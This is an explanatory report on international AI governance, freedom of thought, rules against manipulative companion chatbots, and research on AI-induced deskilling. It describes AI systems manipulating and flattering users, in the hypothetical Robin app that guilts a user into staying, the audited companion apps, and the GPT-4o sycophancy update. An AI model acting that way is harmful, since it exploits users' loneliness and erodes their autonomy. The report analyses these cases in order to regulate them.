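| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause | International dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" |
| Russia | Reducing risk begins with human control over what AI does | Each state for itself, with talks between governments by consensus |
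| China | Development and security deserve equal weight | States in closer cooperation |

No one in this table argues that machines should decide. France and Russia describe human control in almost the same terms but differ on who should exercise it.

The American position rests on a serious argument about concentrated control over AI. In the 2025 debate, the US delegation warned that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that somebody will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". An international body that could forbid any advanced model would hold enormous power. If its officials made a bad decision or a few governments took control of it, people everywhere would have to live with the result.

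But rejecting an international body would still leave control of AI concentrated. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, according to the UN Panel. Without global rules, two governments and a handful of companies would decide for nearly everyone else. The argument is also weaker against modest measures such as a common definition of an AI incident, which would give officials little power over anyone.

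The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quotes Bengio's case for international action, which is that no country can contain these risks alone. The Australian disclosure illustrates his point, since careful Australian rules would not have changed how OpenAI ran its agents. His proposals to the Council range from easy to very hard. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists a shared system for reporting incidents and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that he also called for licensing of the most advanced systems. Agents can cross borders, which is a strong reason to share information about them and shows that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous system. But a licensing authority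 might not recognise such a system in time.

The company heads asked for more international coordination than their own government wants. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that it can be aligned, monitored and kept safe, and he wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. OpenAI itself would have found that evidence requirement demanding that summer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building ways for states to verify what advanced systems can do. Critics may suspect that large companies favor rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That would be a reason to examine the details of a standard closely, but it doesn't make the warnings false.

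Russia's approach, in which humans keep control and each state sets its own terms, works for a country that builds its own models. A country that rents models from abroad can also set its own rules, but the Panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems. They would have to rely on the developer's assurance that the rules had been followed.

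China has been more consistent in its support for global governance, and it asked the Council to agree on it again in 2025. It emphasizes inclusiveness and development. It is hard to tell how much control over its own companies it would accept, because general support for cooperation commits a government to very little. The United States and China have nevertheless made a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The comparison with aviation suggests that two rivals would start with roughly this kind of deal. Anything more ambitious would be hard to pass in the Security Council, where either country can veto a resolution.

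### Access and dependence

For many developing countries, the problem is that they have never had control over AI, not that they might lose it one day. In the 2025 debate, the president of Somalia warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and that the continent refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and private companies could do with so much power.

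Developing countries have had little say in the rules on AI. The UN Panel cites a UN finding that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. At a Global Network Initiative event, López said that the Dialogue should help these countries build capacity so that the many overlapping processes don't overwhelm them.

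Wider access was the demand shared by the most delegations in Geneva, and EJIL: Talk! considers it the theme most likely to lead to actual commitments. But access can deepen dependence. As the moderator at the same event said, "access without agency is dependence". Suppose a health ministry puts a foreign company's chatbot in every rural clinic. Nurses get good advice that they didn't have before. The company can later raise the price or change how the chatbot answers, and a foreign government can order the company to cut off the service. The ministry can't inspect the system, and after ten years clinic staff may have forgotten how they managed without it.

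This is Dana's predicament on the scale of a country, and again, relying on others isn't a loss in itself. Most countries import medicines without feeling they have given up their independence. But a health ministry can usually have a medicine tested or buy a similar one elsewhere. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, told a Geneva panel that the lack of capacity for oversight is one of the least-discussed AI divides. A ministry that could evaluate the chatbot before buying it, and switch to another if the answers got worse, would have much less to fear.

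Open-weight models are another option. Their developers publish the model, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and adapt it. The ministry could keep its patients' data at home and adjust the model to local languages, and nobody could take the model away. The Panel recognises these advantages but warns that the developer can no longer see how people use the model or intervene when they misuse it, and that others can remove its safeguards. Outsiders have no control over a proprietary model, and its developer has the best chance of preventing misuse, though the Panel thinks even that is not good enough at present.

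The aim of giving more countries control over AI favours releasing models, which conflicts with the aim of keeping dangerous systems under control. Both aims can still be met for most of what a clinic needs, since a model that translates and helps with triage doesn't have to be good at breaking into computers. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Security Council in 2025 that researchers should build smaller systems that learn from far less data, which more countries could then develop for themselves. The conflict is hardest to avoid with the most advanced general-purpose models, because the same model has both the useful abilities and the dangerous ones.

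### Red lines

Some campaigners want governments to set aside the argument about who should govern AI in general and agree to ban a few uses of it. A public call in September 2025 sought an international agreement on such red lines by the end of 2026.

That target will almost certainly be missed. The co-chairs' four areas of convergence include no prohibition, and the Dialogue won't meet again until 3 and 4 May 2027, in New York. Even then, its new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, will work towards common understandings on priorities rather than a treaty.

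Civil-society groups tried to bring red lines into the Dialogue itself. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* asked for all discussion of AI governance to start from international human rights standards. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists the prohibitions that the groups wanted in the co-chairs' summary:

- biometric mass surveillance;
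- systems that give citizens a social score;
- manipulative AI design;
- AI that applies lethal force;
- AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

They also wanted companies to assess the effects on human rights before any harm occurs.

The items on this list have very different prospects. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons overlaps with the last item, and governments give up little by supporting the ban because hardly any state wants private groups to have such weapons. But governments carry out mass surveillance themselves, so limits on it would restrict their own power.

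The ban on manipulative design would best protect people's thinking, but it would also be the hardest to write. Inspectors can recognise a recipe for a pathogen, but to apply a rule against manipulation they would have to decide when a chatbot that keeps a user company, agrees with her and remembers what she likes begins to act against her interests.

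## How law and company rules try to protect thought and autonomy

Lawmakers and AI companies have nevertheless tried to write such rules, and one hypothetical case shows how far each rule reaches. Suppose Dana subscribes to a companion app with a chatbot friend called Robin. One night she types that she is going to bed. Robin replies that it will be alone all night and asks whether she has grown tired of it. Dana feels guilty and stays for another hour, although nobody has threatened her and she could close the app at any moment. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, some real companion apps responded manipulatively when users said goodbye.

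### A right without exceptions

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Article 19 guarantees the right to hold opinions without interference and, separately, freedom of expression. Governments may limit expression and religious practice if the limit is set by law and is necessary for a purpose such as public order, public health or the rights of others, but they may not limit thought at all. A government may not suspend Article 18 even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

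It makes sense to protect thought more strongly than speech, because an unexpressed thought can't injure other people the way speech can. A government may ban a speech that incites violence, but it may not punish someone for privately agreeing with it. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief by the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR), uses the legal terms *forum internum* for the protected inner sphere and *forum externum* for the outer world of expression.

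In 1993 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, stated that the right protects thought "on all matters", so it protects Dana's opinion of her manager as much as her faith. René Cassin, who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, called freedom of thought the origin of all other rights. But the drafters never defined thought, and courts have rarely had to define it.

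In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, gave the first substantial account of the right within the UN system, in report A/76/380. He proposed four elements, which ODIHR adopts:

- People need not reveal their thoughts.
- Nobody may punish them for their thoughts, real or inferred.
- Nobody may alter their thoughts by impermissible means, such as coercion, manipulation or interference with the brain.
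- States must create conditions in which people can think freely, for instance through education and access to information.

AI makes it easy to guess what people think. Companies already combine purchases, location and age into profiles of individual customers, and ODIHR expects devices that measure brain activity to reveal more. If an AI system concludes from someone's reading that they sympathise with a banned group, and an official cancels their security clearance as a result, the official has punished them for an inferred thought, even if the inference is wrong. ODIHR adds that people who know somebody is watching them may change what they think as well as what they do.

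ODIHR's main concern about the alteration of thought is the systems that choose what people see online. These systems select whatever is likely to keep a user's attention, while leaving a "strong illusion of choice". People also find it harder to question an AI system's output when its developer treats the inner workings as a trade secret, and automation bias makes them less inclined to try. Under the duty to create good conditions, ODIHR discusses how generative AI works well in only a small number of languages, since a person's native language is part of how they organise their thoughts.

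Some of this stretches the right a long way. A biased dataset or a narrow choice of languages can make people's thinking poorer without anybody interfering with their minds, much as a bad school does. These problems fit better under the duty to create good conditions. That duty can't be absolute in the same sense, because a government can always refrain from punishing a thought but has to divide a limited budget among schools, libraries and other needs.

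### Where persuasion ends

Because the right has no exceptions, what it prohibits depends on what counts as interference. If Robin's message violated freedom of thought, no government could permit such a message, however small its effect, and the same reasoning might rule out sad music in a charity appeal. If only something like brainwashing counts, the right protects people from almost nothing they are likely to face. ODIHR accepts that freedom of thought does not protect people from other people's ideas or everyday persuasion.

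Shaheed suggested four factors for deciding, case by case, whether an influence is undue: consent, concealment, unequal power and harm. Dana consented to a friendly chatbot, and perhaps to a needy one if she chose Robin's personality from a menu, but she did not knowingly agree to messages the company had selected because they keep people online. Concealment depends on whether a reasonable person would have been aware of the intended influence. A reasonable person would see that Robin is asking Dana to stay, but not that the company may have tested several ways of asking.

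Power is clearly unequal because the company can compare millions of goodbyes to learn which reply works, while Dana knows only her own. The harm is harder to judge because one lost hour is slight, but an hour every night for a year could affect her health and her job. The factors mostly count against the company but do not settle the matter, and Shaheed did not say how many of them an influence must fail.

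Dana's mother might also say on the phone that she will be alone all evening. She has power over her daughter and may well be using guilt deliberately, but hardly anyone would want a human rights court to look into it. Unlike Robin, she really will be alone, so Dana's guilt is a response to something true. She also can't test different versions of the line on a million people and keep the one that works best.

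Sjors Ligthart and Naomi van de Pol, whose work ODIHR summarises, consider when an interference with the mind deserves absolute protection and when the weaker right to privacy is enough. Relevant factors include how severe the mental effects are, whether the method bypasses the person's control over their own thoughts, and how vulnerable the person is. Courts already judge severity under the ban on torture and degrading treatment, which is also absolute, when they decide whether treatment was bad enough to fall under it. A severity test therefore seems compatible with an absolute right, even though such a right should rule out weighing interests. The test would be harder to apply to interferences with thought, because courts have very few cases to guide them, compared with decades of cases on ill-treatment.

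A government does not have to resolve this to stop Robin. A rule about what an app may tell a departing user restricts the company's expression, and Article 19 permits such restrictions where necessary to protect health or the rights of others. The government would have to show that the rule was necessary, which is much easier than showing that Robin had coerced Dana's thoughts. It would also have to act, because the covenant binds states, not companies, so Dana cannot use it against the app's maker. She can, however, argue that her government has failed to protect her.

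### From principles to prohibitions

Several newer texts deal with AI specifically. They differ greatly in how much they demand and of whom.

| Text | Relevant wording, in brief | Whom it binds | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, 2021 | People may cede control to AI in limited contexts, but that decision remains theirs | No one; it guides member states | Non-binding |
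| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, 2024 | Measures to "respect human dignity and individual autonomy" | States that ratify it | Binding once five signatories have ratified, three of them Council members |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm | Those who supply or use AI systems in the EU | Ban has applied since 2 February 2025 |
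| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Assess and reduce risks that include harmful manipulation and loss of control | Developers that sign it | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| UNESCO recommendation on neurotechnology, 2025 | Protect autonomy and freedom of thought when technology reads or alters the brain | No one; it guides member states | Non-binding |
| China's measures on human-like AI services, 2026 | No inducing emotional dependence; no obstructing a user who wants to leave | Providers serving the public in mainland China | In force since 15 July 2026 |

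The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. In 2019, before chatbots became popular, its Committee of Ministers warned in a declaration quoted by ODIHR that fine-grained, personalised persuasion by algorithms could affect people's "cognitive autonomy". The convention gives governments a duty to address this concern but lets them choose how. A government could ban messages like Robin's, or it could argue that its existing consumer law already respects Dana's autonomy. Under the convention, states should also protect people's ability to form opinions freely, but as part of protecting democracy, so this provision would matter more if Robin were telling Dana how to vote.

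UNESCO's 2021 recommendation is more specific about chatbots, calling on states to ensure that people can recognise when an AI system is imitating a human and can effectively refuse to interact with it. Dana knows that Robin is a machine, but Robin has made it harder to refuse. Nobody can enforce the recommendation, so its effect depends on whether governments write it into their own laws.

The 2025 recommendation would apply to Robin only if the app also used a device such as a headset to measure Dana's brain activity, perhaps to detect when her attention was drifting. ODIHR expects companies to combine such data with the profiles they already hold. It quotes a draft of the recommendation that describes autonomy as relational, meaning that it grows out of a person's dealings with other people and affects them in turn. This idea is useful even for an ordinary chatbot, because if Dana keeps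 talking to Robin instead of phoning a friend, she misses a conversation that might have given her a different view of her life.

Article 5 of the AI Act is the first rule in the table that could directly cost the company money. A regulator would have to establish several things:

- The app used a subliminal technique, or one that was purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- The technique materially distorted Dana's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
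- She made a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have made.
- This caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The company could dispute all four. It might say that nobody wrote Robin's message, because the chatbot learned to plead during training that rewarded long conversations. The Act covers techniques that have the *effect* of distorting behaviour as well as those meant to distort it, and its preamble says the company need not have intended harm. But lawyers could still argue over the word "purposefully". Salvaggio's complaint about the UN Panel's language matters here, because a company would benefit if a court accepted that its chatbot had simply "developed" a habit.

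Dana might also have stayed up anyway. That would be hard to disprove for one person, but the company may have compared users who received a guilt-inducing reply with users who received a plain goodnight. If the first group stayed 40 minutes longer on average, a regulator that obtained the results would have good evidence of an effect. The company's best defence is probably that the reply did too little harm. The preamble allows for harm that builds up over time, so the regulator could count a year of lost sleep, but a user who stayed up twice could show little harm. The preamble also exempts common and legitimate commercial practices such as lawful advertising.

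A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on this list, although Robin's message depends on it. A regulator could argue that being isolated is a social situation.

The EU's code of practice covers models rather than apps. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Robin's plea to one tired subscriber is far too small to count. But if the developer of the model that runs Robin has signed the code, it has to consider whether the model is becoming unusually good at persuading people over long conversations. The code also covers loss of control. Even if Dana finds it difficult to switch Robin off, Robin poses no such risk as long as the company can do so.

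### China's rules on dependence

China comes closest to explicitly prohibiting Robin's message. Article 19 of its measures on human-like AI services, which five government agencies issued in April 2026, requires providers to offer an easy way to leave. When a user asks to leave through a button, a voice command or a keyword, the provider must promptly end the interaction and may not obstruct the user by continuing it. If Dana types "log off" and Robin pleads with her, the company has broken the rule whether or not she stays, and nobody has to measure the harm. If she only writes that she should probably get some sleep, it's less clear that she has asked to leave.

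Other articles deal with dependence more broadly. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not design services to replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. They also may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a prominent reminder that AI is generating the conversation.

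All users also get a reminder of the time after every two hours of continuous use, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the measures (2026). Dana, who stayed for one hour, would not have received one. Latham & Watkins list the reminder among the steps for users who seem dependent, but in the translation it is a separate duty.

The ban on inducing dependence can be read in different ways. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) gives an English version that forbids providers to cater excessively to users, induce dependence *or* undermine their real relationships. Latham & Watkins uses "and" instead of "or". Under that wording, a company might not break the ban if its users became dependent on Robin but still saw their friends.

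When China published draft measures at the end of 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that it was unclear whether they covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, customer service, education and factual question-answering, unless these involve such interaction. Robin is clearly covered. The general chatbot that discussed Dana's manager with her may not be, although that conversation had a much larger effect on her life. Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

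The Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures' definitions need work and that the position of the companies involved is unclear. They would separate the duties of direct providers, such as Robin's maker, from those of indirect ones. They also consider the test of who is vulnerable too simple, and propose taking a user's mental state into account. This would cover a healthy 35-year-old who is desperately lonely, whom the EU's list also misses. But a company would first have to find out the user's mental state, which could conflict with Shaheed's first element, that people need not reveal their thoughts.

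The fines are small, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) when a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and twice that when the violation has harmed someone's life or health. Suppose Robin has 100,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, and guilt stops 2% of them from cancelling. The company gains $20,000 a month, which is more than the ordinary maximum fine. The greater threat to the company is that the authorities can order it to stop providing the service. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so Robin's maker, with $12 million a year in turnover, would risk about $840,000.

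Bye and Kuhlmann, citing Bloomberg News, report that major Chinese platforms responded to the measures by removing their companion functions entirely, which cut millions of users off from their accumulated conversations. Those users lost a relationship they valued because of rules meant to keep them or others from depending on it too much. The measures require providers to give advance notice, where they can, before ending a service. This gives users a little of what GPT-4o users wanted, but notice is little comfort to someone who had nobody else to talk to.

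Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares China's draft with laws on companion chatbots in New York and California. On Xin's account, the American approach treats AI as a neutral tool and lets users decide what relationship to have with it, so the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. China's approach assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to build social values into the system. Under the American approach, Dana has to deal with Robin's plea herself unless she is in danger. China's approach protects her sleep, but requires somebody to decide which values to build in.

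In China, the state decides what content is allowed. The article that bans emotional manipulation also bans content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", an official term for accounts of history that the Communist Party rejects. Training data must conform to the same values. So a companion in China may not make Dana feel guilty about going to bed, or help her think through certain doubts about her government. The rule against guilt is a good one that other countries could adopt without the rest. As a whole, though, the measures protect users from manipulation by companies but not from the state.

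### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Robin's maker probably didn't train its own model. If it pays OpenAI or Anthropic to use one of their models, that company's rules also apply. Each company publishes a document describing how its models should behave and uses it in training. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them whenever they like.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's explanation of human agency: "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". The model should also approach questions objectively by default and not take a user's side merely because it thinks the user would like that.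 If Dana's first chatbot had followed this rule, it might have asked what her manager would say.

The Spec addresses the risk of paternalism in a passage quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI warns there against models that follow instructions only literally, seek immediate approval, or privately decide what somebody "really" wants. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can point this out and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Diego needed the same protection from his digital twin. Under the Spec, the model should also support human attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down.

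The value of agency clearly counts against Robin's use of guilt, but also in favour of letting adults have the companions they ask for. Suppose Dana has told Robin to play a jealous boyfriend who hates it when she leaves. This might be a harmless game, and according to Mowshowitz, users can explicitly override many of the Spec's principles. A sensible model could stay in character for a line or two, then drop the act once she seemed serious about leaving. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, and so teach the model little about hard cases like this one.

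Robin's maker might itself instruct the model to discourage goodbyes. OpenAI lets developers direct their own applications, but only within limits it sets. The firmest limits are the red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which apply to every use of its models. Mowshowitz reports that the revision left them unchanged. They include a commitment not to let anyone use the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. An app that makes 100,000 people feel guilty every night plausibly violates that commitment, but OpenAI would have to notice the violation and be willing to lose a paying customer over it.

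In the current version of *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its chatbot, Claude, to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. The company's concern is that Claude's nudges could add up across society, like the slight lean in advice to a million employees. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Robin won't be lonely, so Robin's plea fails this test.

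The constitution also limits what Robin's maker could order. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it does for users but cannot turn it against them, for example by having it exploit their emotions. This addresses the case more explicitly than anything in the EU's texts. However, Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

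Anthropic considers reliance on AI acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn programming. Dana's reliance on Robin would pass this test, as it would pass Frankfurt's, even if a year of nightly conversations had itself led her to endorse them. Christman's test would be a better guide because it also covers how the reliance developed, but a chatbot can hardly apply it from inside the conversation.

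OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic says that Claude may fall short of the constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the well-known case of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's specification prohibited this. The written rule did not prevent the failure, but it let outsiders point out that OpenAI had not kept to it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that publishing its intentions gives people something concrete to examine and question.

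OpenAI has since tested specifically for emotional reliance. It reported in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT, and that this had reduced responses falling short of its standards by 65–80%. That figure covers conversations with people in distress generally, not just those involving emotional reliance. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the standards and reported the results itself, and the update did not change companion apps built by other businesses.

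Robin's maker can avoid both companies' rules by downloading an open-weight model and training it to keep users talking. Dana would then have only the law to protect her, and how well it did so would depend on where she lived.

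## Whether using AI weakens skill and judgement

Most of these rules deal with chatbots that manipulate people. They would do little about an honest, helpful chatbot that did so much of Dana's thinking that she got worse at it. Researchers have run many studies since 2025 on whether this happens, and the answer depends heavily on which of three effects they measured.

Dana might lose a skill she already had. If she used to read contracts herself and now always asks a chatbot, she may struggle to read them when it is unavailable. She might never learn a skill, such as using her new employer's accounting software, because AI has operated it for her since her first week. Or she might try less hard while she has help, and be as good as ever once she has to manage alone.

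A test without AI can't always show whether a person has lost a skill. If someone does badly with accounting software, a researcher still needs to know whether they were ever able to use it and whether they were trying during the test.

### Experienced doctors without AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and mark anything suspicious. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so their doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unassisted examinations from the three months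 before the software arrived with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. There are three ways to express this fall:

- The absolute fall is 28.4 − 22.4 = 6 percentage points. For every 1,000 patients, doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer.
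- The relative fall is 6 ÷ 28.4, or about 21%. Doctors found adenomas in roughly a fifth fewer patients than before.
- The *odds* of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, after adjustment for differences between the patients. Odds compare the patients in whom doctors found an adenoma with those in whom they didn't, so they can change by a larger percentage than the detection rate.

People often confuse percentages with percentage points. In a letter to the journal about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) wrote that performance fell by 6.0%, which makes the relative fall sound less than a third as large as it was. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the relative fall could be from about 6% to 37%.

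It is unclear how much harm this did. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. But these numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

A before-and-after comparison also can't show what would have happened that winter without AI, and the study had no similar centres that never bought the software to compare with. If the detection rate at such centres had fallen from 28.4% to 25.4% over the same months, AI would explain only half of the Polish fall.

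Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study had no record of how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important omission and thinks that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after the statistical adjustment. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since more ordinary results usually follow unusually good ones.

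On days when the AI was switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, and this is the result that fits least easily with deskilling. It is also lower than the 28.4% from before the software arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes one trial in which the rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% with AI. If the software helped the Polish doctors too, then either they had become less careful even with its help, or the patients and workload had made adenomas harder to find.

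Budzyń and colleagues also suggest, from the same figures, that other trials may have overstated the benefits of AI. In their second period, AI seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. But if using AI had already made the doctors worse at unassisted work, part of that improvement would only make up for the skill they had lost.

A longer trial from Norway found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a slightly different measure from the one used in the Polish study. Mori took part in both studies.

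| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. After adjusting for differences between individual doctors, the researchers found that the group did almost exactly as well afterwards as at the start. They did not adjust this comparison for differences between patients, who were older in the last phase and so more likely to have polyps. The doctors had also gained well over a year of experience by then. Either change could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error still allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

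Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of when they tested the doctors. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If the effect fades once AI is gone, the Polish doctors may have become less vigilant without losing any skill. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, which both studies cite, doctors' eyes moved less over the image when they had AI, which supports this explanation. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

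Van de Sande and colleagues offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors whose software reliably spots polyps may practise spotting them less and concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. This is harmful only if nobody keeps up the skills that doctors need when the software fails, so the letter recommends regular periods of work with the AI switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied in the same issue, describing their study as a way to generate hypotheses and citing evidence that automation has weakened airline pilots' manual skills.

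Sánchez's review of AI and clinical reasoning, published in October 2026, appraised nine main studies. Only the Polish study measured how doctors performed without AI after getting used to it, and the review treats its result as a signal that needs confirming. The Polish study and the Norwegian trial together suggest that experienced doctors may do worse while they are used to having AI, but there is little evidence yet that the decline lasts.

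### People who never learn the skill

The evidence is more consistent for people who are learning something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half the programmers, chosen at random, got an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

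The programmers with access to AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. That is 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter, not "17 percent lower" as the article says. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster on average, but all of them finished the second task, while four of the others did not.

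The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. Checking AI-written code requires skill at finding errors, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, cited the need for such oversight as a reason for the study. The company sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious interest in finding that they impair learning.

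The trial was small and tested people immediately after a single session. They were told to work as fast as possible, which probably made delegating more attractive. Programmers now also hand whole tasks to AI agents. Shen and Tamkin expect this to impair learning more than using a chat assistant does, because users no longer have to work out what to ask.

In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Experiments without such checks may underestimate the effect of AI, because their comparison groups include people who secretly used it.

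Other studies of programmers point the same way:

- *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), with at most 35 developers, found that AI sped up their work but that they were then slower at tasks such as finding bugs. They generally knew that they understood the generated code less well.
- *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI with 26 who didn't. On one task the AI group took about half as long. Immediately afterwards, 48% of them could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. At a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4%.

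It isn't surprising that people forget a line they never wrote, and a programmer can understand a program without remembering its wording. But the students who had used AI also did worse overall on the retention quiz both times they took it.

Two studies, each described only briefly in another paper, suggest that such effects can last. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Barcaui found lasting harm to undergraduates' performance after coursework with AI. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily answer, and they later did worse on supervised test questions. The analysis uses far more data than any experiment has collected, but other changes affecting students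 over those ten years may have contributed to the results.

Studies in which people choose whether to use AI are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask AI for help in the middle phase. When they had to work alone again, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, about 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who hadn't. But people who find puzzles difficult are presumably more likely to ask for help. The study better supports the finding that people's results with AI were a poor guide to how well they would do without it.

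*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and looked in their practice records for a pattern it associates with AI use. Among ordinary users, a stronger pattern went with slower improvement. This was not the case among users who also appeared on the rosters of two elite competitions, and some of them who moved further towards the pattern did better in contests without AI. They may have used AI to practise more, while others used it to avoid practice, or the elite competitions may have selected people who would have improved anyway.

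Failing to learn from AI's help is also different from losing ability. Shen and Tamkin mention a study of consultants without technical backgrounds who could do data science with AI but not after losing access to it. The study compared AI to an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift heavy things but leaves them neither stronger nor weaker when they take it off.

### People who stop trying

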